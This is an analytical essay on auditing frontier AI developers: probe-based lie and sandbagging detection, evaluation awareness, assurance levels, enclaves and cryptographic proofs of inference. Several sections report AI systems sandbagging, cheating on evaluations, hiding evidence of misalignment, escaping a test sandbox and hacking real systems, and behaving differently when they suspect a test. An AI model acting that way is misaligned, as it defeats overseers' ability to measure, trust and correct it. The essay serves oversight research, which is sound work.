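The second task was to catch a developer that answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5 however many queries the auditor made. Access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08, the last internal layer added 0.06, and the first layer added another 0.05. A dishonest developer can easily swap one plausible answer for another, but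 has more trouble faking all the internal activity that should have produced that answer.

In the third task, the probes had to recognize lies told by four open language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the internal layer closest to the output raised the probes' scores by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer and 100 transcripts, a probe scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. So a little gray-box access helps an auditor check for lies a lot, though further access may add little, at least with this method. Casper and colleagues were right that access matters, but how much it matters depends on the claim being checked.

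The same experiment supports the objection that white-box methods are immature. Probes with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on kinds absent from their training data. On one of the new kinds, the probes did no better than chance on two of the models. More training data sometimes made the probes perform worse, apparently because they learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. An auditor doesn't know in advance what kind of lie a frontier model might tell, so 0.67 is the more relevant figure. The gap between the two scores is also a reason to check whether a probe with a high detection rate was trained on the kind of lie it was tested on.

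*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in detecting models made to underperform on tests. A red team of three or four people prepared five versions of an open language model. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to confuse the investigators. A blue team that didn't know which was which put in 160 hours of work, reading transcripts, varying prompts and probing activations. It classified one of the five models correctly.

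The black-box methods failed because the red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's answers. The probes did better, correctly flagging one sandbagger, but the odd habits also set off false alarms, and the blue team had trouble deciding when to trust the probes' results. In a second phase, the blue team could also train the models, and it got two of five right. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

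This result is fairly strong support for letting auditors fine-tune models, since fine-tuning was the only method that reliably brought out the hidden ability. It gives little reason to trust an auditor who reports that probes found nothing. Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden abilities may be easier to bring out in password-locked models than in models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals, and that ten models and one blue team are too few for statistical conclusions. White-box methods are immature, but black-box testing did worse in the same game. If anything, researchers need more access to real models to improve white-box methods.

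### Risks inside the company and before release

Events in 2026 made it much harder to argue that an audit can start with the product the public uses. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and Anthropic and Meta then said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

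Testing a released model is too late to catch an incident that happens during development. Apollo Research argues that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught the Hugging Face case, because it arose much earlier. Apollo wants to work as an embedded auditor, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the order of events supports it. A misaligned model could also do damage that outlasts it, such as tampering with the training of its successor, and testing the released model wouldn't reveal that.

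GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* likewise observes that third-party evaluations have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. The difference shows in the four claims that Apollo Research thinks a developer must be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developers' control:

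- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency toward it.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
- Staff would notice subversive reasoning if it occurred.

Testing the finished model mainly helps check the claim about the model's tendencies. An auditor needs training records to check the claim about rewards, and the company's own logs to check the claim about internal use. The claim about noticing problems depends on both the monitors and the people who respond to their alerts. Apollo acknowledges elsewhere that developers have more context for investigating their own training runs than any outsider could feasibly build up, so an auditor with only the records would still be at a disadvantage. This is the main argument for placing auditors inside the company.

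### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, gives auditors another reason to want deeper access. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) describes a wider problem with oversight, which relies on benchmarks that fail to capture how models "perform for the test".

Auditors without deeper access can judge whether a model is aware of being tested only from what it writes, which is incomplete evidence. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 0.8% of cases, while tools that read its activations found unspoken signs of this suspicion in 6.5%. These tools can be wrong, as the lie-detection results show, but an auditor who sees only text cannot check the 0.8% figure against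 another measurement.

Apollo also reports that in its experiment with OpenAI on the o3 model, the rate of covert misbehavior rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers deleted the model's reasoning about being in a test. In another comparison, they inserted such reasoning and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary customer doesn't have the access needed to delete or insert text in the middle of a model's reasoning.

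Apollo concludes from this that evaluators must assume that models' awareness of being tested is always present and materially affects every black-box result, which goes further than the evidence. The o3 experiment tested one model in scenarios meant to tempt it, and a test of whether a model can write a working exploit isn't invalid just because the model knows it is a test. Black-box testers can also partly address the problem by making their tests more like ordinary use. But a black-box test that finds no deception is now weak evidence that a model never deceives its developers.

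### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it could query both the final checkpoint and a version without safeguards, and it could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its coding agent for outside assessors, updated answers to a questionnaire about key claims, some benchmark scores, and information about internal incidents. METR's list of what it received doesn't include weights, activations or training records.

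This access let METR see that Sol was cheating but did not give it a way to correct for that. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for some tasks, for example, Sol hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR's estimate of how long a task Sol can complete ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

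None of the scoring rules is satisfactory. Scoring cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while scoring it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding those attempts leaves METR no data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. Even the standard rule, which treats cheating as failure, gave a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and instructions may have influenced how often Sol cheated.

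More access to the model would not have solved this problem, because the fault lay partly in the tasks. NIST explains that an agent that can run code has many more opportunities to find unintended solutions, so tests of agents have to resist gaming. METR's failure to get a robust number is therefore a reason to improve tests as much as to deepen access.

An outsider who sees only a finished model can't tell whether it misbehaves less or hides its misbehavior better. METR saw Sol cheat and conceal misbehavior, and OpenAI reported incidents in which Sol told another instance of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that this behavior was so overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, since worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. If a future model showed much less misbehavior, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned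 to evade detection. METR considers this impossible to check in a traditional evaluation before release, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

METR still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account, and that the company could have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

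### Four abstraction errors

An auditor can examine one part of a company thoroughly, report on it accurately and still mislead readers about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as typical. Besides its public product, a frontier developer has research models, previews for partners, versions fine-tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company's production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. An auditor who had examined only the public product could have correctly reported that it had those guardrails and still not have learned that agents elsewhere in the company were running without them.

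Configuration drift means that the system has changed since the audit, or was never quite the one the auditor tested, even if the model is the same. The developer may have relaxed a filter, added a tool or begun sending some requests to another model. The two variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested shared a checkpoint but behaved very differently with the biological filters off. That change was an improvement, but a change for the worse would be just as easy to miss. The UK AI Security Institute suggests testing again after significant changes such as a new web search tool, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) or an interface that lets customers fine-tune the model.

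A system built from safe parts can also be unsafe, which Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety. Suppose an assistant summarizes a company's private files and a separate tool posts text to a public website. Each may pass its own test, but an agent that can use both could publish the files. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities. In both cases the auditor has to test the assembled system under realistic conditions.

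The fourth error, boundary mismatch, concerns security. A company may protect its public interface with logins, rate limits and abuse monitoring but leave its stored weights or training systems less protected. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the public safeguards, so an auditor who finds the interface secure has learned little about the more serious risk. Brundage and colleagues know of at least two frontier developers that have lost AI research secrets to theft, and suspect there have been more.

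White-box access to a single model does not prevent these errors. An auditor could have every weight of the flagship model and learn nothing about an unannounced research model or a badly protected server. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the lead auditor to cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and decision-making. Records of computing use, for instance, can reveal a large undisclosed training run. The higher assurance levels in their scheme require more of this coverage. But an auditor with a fixed budget who examines everything will examine each part less closely, so a narrow audit that states its limits may sometimes be more useful.

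### What output tests still do well

Tests of outputs have found serious flaws. An outside partner watching Claude Fable 5.1's behavior noticed it reading files beyond its sandbox. SecureBio read the answers of the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra and discovered how rarely it refused, though SecureBio learned this only because OpenAI let it test with the filters off. Apollo asks for white-box access but grants that black-box evaluations have been valuable as a preliminary check.

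Output tests are good at disproving safety claims, because a failure in an output counts whatever access the tester had, but they are much worse at confirming them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with AI tools for lawyers, argues that testers can confirm only the failures visible in the output, so the failure rate they measure is a lower bound on the real one. This bound applies only to the cases they tested. If they picked unusually difficult cases, the failure rate in ordinary use could be lower than the measured rate.

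Black-box testing also needs less cooperation. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators, who have more access, with a large body of outside auditors, who have more independence. The larger group can try many more ideas, and a developer cannot easily influence all of its members. For claims about discrimination, where more queries helped more than deeper access, a regulator would do better to give auditors a large query budget than to press for access to the weights. For claims about hidden objectives or honest reporting, extra queries are a poor substitute for deeper access. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* says that Apollo Research, METR and the US government's CAISI lack both the time and the model access for rigorous testing.

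### Access is not evidence

After key AI companies promised to let outside evaluators see their operations, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure the results are useful. The objection in its title is a good one, because an auditor can have a great deal of access and still produce a report with no reliable information.

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested a small version of the problem by having a language model write audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy, with different kinds of evidence to cite. When the model had only evidence drawn from the passage, it cited about 4 items per report. When it instead had readings from inside another language model, it cited about 10, but human reviewers found these reports less well grounded in the passage, scoring them 3.25 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.52 for the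 reports based on passage evidence.

Yoo then gave the auditor internal readings from the wrong case for each report. The auditor still cited nearly 10 items per report. Reviewers judged that 39 of those 60 reports were largely correct about the policy but seriously misused evidence. Only 3 of the 39 contained any warning that the evidence was weak, so a reader of the others would have seen a sensible conclusion supported by unrelated technical evidence.

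The experiment used a small model as auditor and a task whose answers were already in the passage, so it gives no reason to think that internal evidence is useless for finding deception. Human specialists might also have noticed the swap. But the experiment does show that a report's quality can't be judged by how much internal evidence it contains. Yoo's best results for usefulness came from combining both kinds of evidence, although misuse also rose. An auditor could use the swapped-evidence check by giving whoever analyzes the internal data some material from an unrelated model and seeing whether the conclusions change.

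Access can also fall short because the developer decides what it covers. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation of the Hugging Face breach consisted of three researchers spending six days at OpenAI's offices. Their seven questions were all agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. They could not query the main model involved, so they had less freedom to test it than an ordinary customer has with a public model.

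An auditor should first decide which observation would disprove the claim, then ask for the access needed to make that observation. This is not a reason to give auditors less access. To check the claim that OpenAI did not train Sol against its chain of thought, the auditor would need the training records and the right to choose which runs to inspect, but not the weights.

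## Choosing how deep an audit must go and protecting company secrets

An auditor who obtains a company's training records still has to decide whether to believe them. The records may contain mistakes, or someone may have left out a training run on purpose. Catching a deliberate omission takes much more time and access than catching a mistake. Brundage and colleagues based their four grades of audit, the AI Assurance Levels, on that difference.

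### The four AI Assurance Levels

Each level adds to the access of the level below it.

| | Level 1 (limited) | Level 2 (moderate) | Level 3 (high) | Level 4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Several versions of one system through its interface, with output probabilities, chains of thought and filters the auditor can switch off; a few internal documents | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; computing records; staff across departments | White-box access to all models; any process, record or relevant employee | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; inspections at short notice |
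| Methods | Private tests, limited red-teaming, document review | Repeating some of the company's own tests; checking for sandbagging; matching the tested model to the deployed one | Automated monitoring of deployments and computing use; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Several independent teams; destructive tests of sample hardware; rewards for whistleblowers |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | Sloppiness; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
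| Cannot detect | Any intentional concealment; abilities that take skill to bring out | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Entirely new evasion methods; unknown flaws in established cryptography |
| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

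Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. Their figure for level 4 is probably too low, since it is the same as for level 3 even though level 4 requires extra teams and hardware inspections. A level describes how confident the auditor is in the findings, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

A level 1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. A level 2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. A level 2 audit is therefore enough to catch a careless company, but probably not one that keeps an unfiltered model on a separate computer cluster and leaves it off every list.

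A level 3 auditor doesn't depend on the company's lists. One method is compute accounting, which compares the company's available computing power with its recorded use. Suppose its chips could have supplied 10 million chip-hours in a month and its logs account for 8 million. The auditor can ask about the other 2 million, even if nobody has mentioned a hidden training run. But the company could have falsified the logs, so a level 4 auditor also checks the chips and the logging software.

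### Limited and reasonable assurance in accounting

Accountants have long distinguished two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, they mostly question management and look for oddities in the figures, then report only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, which a full financial audit provides, they test the underlying records and give an opinion on whether the accounts are materially correct. This assurance is high but not absolute, and it covers material misstatements due to fraud as well as error.

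Level 1 resembles limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for it is "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". They concede that work at this level wouldn't count as an audit under some other fields' standards. The sample conclusion for level 2 is positive: the auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. But a level 2 auditor assumes good faith, which a financial auditor is not allowed to do. A buyer who expects as much protection from level 2 as from a financial audit will therefore rely on it too much. Level 3 is closer to a financial audit in how it treats fraud.

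### Whether level 2 arrived on time

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues forecast that level 2 audits would be ready in early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting intellectual property and standardizing methods. No audit published by summer 2026 appears to meet their description of level 2. METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was closer to level 1, as it apparently included no activations or training records.

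The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach went deeper on one incident. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the three investigators reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts, but the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behavior arose during training. AVERI's own pilot that summer tested only the outputs of one low-cost model.

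The forecast looks too optimistic by at least half a year, though the lack of a completed audit doesn't refute it, because the forecast was about what would be feasible. The embedded assessments that OpenAI began in November could reach level 2 if they last for months and the assessors can examine practices across the company. The level 3 forecast, possibly early 2027, now looks optimistic too. Legal pressure will take longer to build. According to MINT Research, an Illinois law will require independent compliance audits from January 1, 2028, for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

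### A hospital, an insurer and a government

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Beyond that, they leave the choice open but suggest weighing the harm a wrong conclusion could do and the company's incentive to cut corners, both of which depend on who is relying on the claim.

Suppose a developer sells a model, M-7, as an office assistant and claims that instructions hidden in a document take control of it in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. A hospital wants to use M-7 to summarize patients' letters. A hidden instruction could make M-7 leak medical records, but the hospital can limit the damage by preventing M-7 from sending messages or opening other files. Any customer can also test for this failure, so a developer that lied would risk being caught.

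Level 1 is enough for the hospital if the auditor tested the configuration being sold and made about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure. That many are needed to support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. One hospital would probably not pay $300,000 for this audit, but a hundred could share the report for $3,000 each.

An insurer covering 400 such hospitals has more to lose, because one working attack could hit all of them in the same week. If each could claim $5 million, the insurer's exposure is $2 billion. It needs to know whether the developer published only the best of several test runs, whether the model in service is the one the developer tested, and how quickly staff repaired earlier failures. Answering those questions requires a level 2 audit. A $1 million audit pays for itself if it removes a 1-in-2,000 chance of the full loss. The auditor could still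 miss a determined fraud, but the insurer can cap its payouts and charge for some of that risk.

A government that wants M-7 on a military network should ask for level 3. Foreign intelligence services would search for the rare instruction that works, and compensation could not undo the loss of secrets. A large contract also gives the developer a strong reason to hide a flaw. Until level 3 is available, the government should keep M-7 away from anything secret, even if a level 2 report is favorable. The government needs only level 1 if M-7 will summarize letters from the public. Brundage and colleagues intend level 4 for more extreme cases, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China on safety standards, where each side would expect the other to exploit any chance to cheat.

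### How long a conclusion lasts

All three buyers need to know when the audit report stops applying, since M-7's developer could relax a filter the day after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as that part is likely to change. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a deep review once or twice a year may be enough. Each training run, release or serious incident should trigger its own review. Filters and other live settings can change at any time, so auditors need software that records changes and raises an alert when the system no longer matches the audited settings.

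An expiry clause for M-7 might state that the result covers a named model version and filter settings, and lapses when the developer changes either or after six months, whichever comes first. The hospital can use the clause only if someone tells it about changes, and at level 1 that has to be the developer. A level 2 auditor can compare statistical patterns in the answers of the audited and deployed models, which should reveal a swapped model but may miss a small change to a filter. At level 3, certificates would lapse automatically after any material change. But monitoring for such changes requires lasting access to live systems, which exposes more of the developer's secrets than a single visit.

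### The developers' case for limiting access

Developers explain their reluctance in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), a report on practices that the forum's member companies use or are considering. It recommends giving assessors only the information they need, protecting training data and model weights, and requiring assessors to show they can handle secrets before receiving any.

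The forum gives several reasons for this caution. Detailed documentation of safeguards could help people get around them, and assessors who receive a model with fewer safeguards need strong security. Repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and may reveal techniques or depend on infrastructure that the company can't share securely. Few outside organizations can do this work rigorously and securely.

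*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) favors deeper access but warns that remote evaluations are vulnerable to model theft, manipulation and data exfiltration (the covert copying of data out of a system). Brundage and colleagues point to legal limits, such as privacy law and export controls that may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain material. They also note the concern that an auditor who works for several developers could carry secrets between them.

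These reasons are strongest for weights, because a thief can run a stolen model and the developer can't take it back. They are weaker for meeting notes or records of a release decision, which might embarrass the company or help a competitor if leaked but couldn't be used to run the model.

The main difficulty with "minimum necessary" is who decides what is necessary. If the developer decides, the auditor can't look for a problem the developer has overlooked or wants to hide. The forum concedes that documents show how a company intended its safeguards to work rather than how they operate, and that reviewers who can't test the safeguards themselves will find fewer new ways around them. The minimum necessary to confirm a claim about a safeguard therefore includes testing it.

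Auditors also have secrets to protect, above all their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need protection and that current methods neglect the evaluators' privacy in particular. These risks are a reason to make access secure rather than refuse it, since companies already show confidential records to financial auditors and potential buyers.

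### Ways to show evidence without losing it

| Method | What it establishes | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site room | The auditor read the records the company provided | Travel, supervision and short visits | Whether the company held records back |
| Managed device, which the developer issues and monitors | What the auditor opened or copied | Equipment, monitoring and slower work | Whether the developer used the log to anticipate the auditor's questions |
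| Clean team | Only named people saw the secret material | Extra staff, and a check on everything they pass on | Whether the team's conclusions are right, since colleagues can't see the evidence |
| Confidentiality contract | Who owes damages after a leak | Legal fees and negotiation | Whether the claim is true; a leaked secret also stays leaked |
| Secure enclave | Approved software ran a hidden test on a hidden model | Under 5% more computing on a suitable chip, plus legal work and code review | Flaws in the chip or in code nobody inspected |
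| Cryptographic proof | A stated model produced a stated answer | Roughly 40 to 95 times the computing of the answer itself | Whether the test was any good |

On-site rooms and clean teams are common in mergers, where a buyer's specialists examine sensitive files but take no part in decisions that the information could bias. In AI audits, rooms and managed devices protect the developer better than the auditor. A log of every file the auditor opens shows the developer where the investigation is heading, so Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the audited company can't observe or influence. A third party could hold the log and show it to the developer only if a leak was suspected.

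Apollo Research wants to read raw chains of thought in bulk. According to MINT Research, Apollo proposes to do so on developer-controlled machines that limit how fast data can leave. An auditor could then read many transcripts but couldn't quickly copy millions of them.

Developers can also divide the work so that no single auditor sees everything. This reduces the damage from a leak but makes abstraction errors more likely, because nobody examines how the parts fit together. Brundage and colleagues suggest AI-generated summaries for material too sensitive to share directly. The auditor then has to trust the model that wrote the summary and whoever instructed it.

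A contract can deter leaks but cannot prevent them, and it may deter them less than it appears to, since a small nonprofit auditor could not pay for the loss of a frontier model's weights.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, and the chip uses a key derived from that secret to sign a fingerprint of all the software it has loaded. The signed fingerprint is called an attestation. An outsider compares the fingerprint with one computed from the published code, and sends in data only if the two match.

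Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how to use an enclave for a test in which neither side sees the other's secrets:

1. One party rents the enclave, and both check its attestation.
2. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, while the auditor uploads the questions and any grading code.
3. Each side reviews the other's code. If part of the code is secret, software confirms that the hidden part uses only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
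4. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

In an early trial in 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used only public material. They tested GPT-2, an old open model, on five rows of a biology dataset, and the test took just over a minute.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran three standard benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Their enclave had no graphics processor, so they had to compress the model. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an ordinary graphics processor produced 202.

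At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on ordinary processors and $0.12 on the graphics processor. The enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper's summary gives this ratio as 21.7, which is the ratio for ordinary processors.

Newer chips have removed most of this overhead. In a summer 2026 pilot, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave on one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed before, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. Trask and colleagues put the overhead below 5%, based on NVIDIA's measurements of the chip rather than on the pilot. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

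In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), Isaac, Messing and Lum explain that one side previously had to take a risk, because either the evaluator showed Google its questions or Google handed over its weights. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software coordinating the pilot's tests, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the evaluators never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

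The pilot's protection was weaker than the design's. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together against them, but in the pilot the cloud provider, Google, was also the company being tested. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, and nobody outside Google could fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint. Some of Google's model code was also not inspected, because Google couldn't easily rewrite all of it with open components. AVERI knew this and accepted it. None of this suggests that Google looked at the questions, but AVERI had to trust Google more than "cryptographic guarantees" implies.

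In the pilot, AVERI saw prompts and answers but no internal records, so the enclave protected a black-box test without making it deeper. MINT Research therefore overstates the result when it presents the pilot as turning the four-level framework into a working design. In principle, an auditor could also run probes on a model's activations inside an enclave, if the developer approved the code. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no score, so the public learned that the method works but nothing about the model's safety. The pilot also didn't test the many linked chips that larger models will need.

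A test in an enclave doesn't by itself show that customers get the same model. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the public service in an enclave as well, so that each answer comes with a record linking it to the audited weights. They also suggest repeating an audit on chips from several manufacturers. That makes a false result harder to produce but gives thieves more targets, since breaking any one enclave would leak the secrets.

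### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptographic proofs don't require trusting a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, it can then compute a proof that the committed model produced that answer from that prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that without such proofs, users can't tell whether a routing service has substituted a cheaper model.

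Earlier cryptographic proof systems were slow even for small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that one called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a single run of Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The paper's own protocol commits to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, but it checks only the values along a path through the network and reveals the weights on that path.

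*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every step of a 4,096-token run by a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. The proof is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one ordinary processor core. Across the models tested, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the text. However, the proofs reveal some information about the model, and about 20,000 of them could leak a secret model's weights, so Solberg recommends the current version only for open models.

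Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the weights hidden, and its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with about 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Solberg, whose system is an alternative to FlashProve, points out that each proof covers only one token by default, and that a truncated reply still passes as a shorter reply. FlashProve's commitment also supports only a limited number of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, avoids that limit but needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or roughly 13 terabytes for a model of Maverick's size.

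An overhead of 40 to 95 times is too much for every customer request but affordable for an audit. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, so proving 300 refusals would cost about $19, and 30,000 about $1,900. An auditor could also ask for proofs of 300 customer replies, chosen at random after the developer sent them. If the developer had used a different model for 1% of replies, the auditor would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of those replies.

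Both systems' proofs cover only a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because the results of ordinary models' arithmetic vary slightly with the hardware. Solberg's whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On two other models, the whole-number versions scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, but those tests don't measure refusals. A developer would therefore have to run its safety tests on the whole-number version and offer that version to customers, or show that the differences don't affect the safety claim.

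A valid proof also doesn't rule out cherry-picking. Meta privately tested 27 model variants on a public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. A developer could similarly prove one good result without disclosing 26 worse ones. To prevent this, the developer and auditor could register each test before running it.

Proofs about a model's answers can't show whether the developer trained it on the auditor's questions. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes proofs of training for models of up to 13 billion parameters, with proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token challenge. Frontier developers train on trillions of tokens, so proving an entire training run is still a long way off. *AViD Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI's account of a meeting on verifying AI development, lists recomputation among the alternatives. A trusted party could repeat a randomly chosen stretch of training from a saved checkpoint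 and compare the resulting weights, but that party would need the weights and training data that developers most want to protect.

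## Choosing, paying and protecting the auditor

An enclave or a cryptographic proof can show that a test ran as described, but people still choose the test, interpret the result and write the conclusion. A developer can influence those people without bribing anyone, because it usually picks and pays the auditor, decides whether the auditor will see the next model, approves the text of the report, and may later hire the person who wrote it.

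METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes this kind of influence unusually frankly. METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. None of the four companies could veto the report, but METR acknowledges that its dependence on good working relationships with them affected the exercise. It let companies withdraw silently, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these decisions may have been reasonable, but readers can't tell what the report would have contained if METR hadn't needed the companies' goodwill.

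### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence on auditors' incentives comes from polluting factories in India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year field experiment they ran with Gujarat's environmental regulator. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in wastewater and smoke, and sent the regulator a report.

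The system's rules already included strong safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify a firm for false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

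The experiment covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the work and left a small profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
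- In the second year, they paid auditors between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The changes cut these false reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. The same firm reported more truthfully at plants that had neither chosen nor paid it, so the improvement can't be explained by more honest firms joining the scheme.

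Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The difference falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if extreme readings from a few very dirty comparison plants are capped. Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those just over it had little to fear from an honest report.

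Because Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the pay mattered, but they did not randomize that change separately. They put the cost of the whole package at about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, the benefits at $7,300.

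### How far the result carries over to AI

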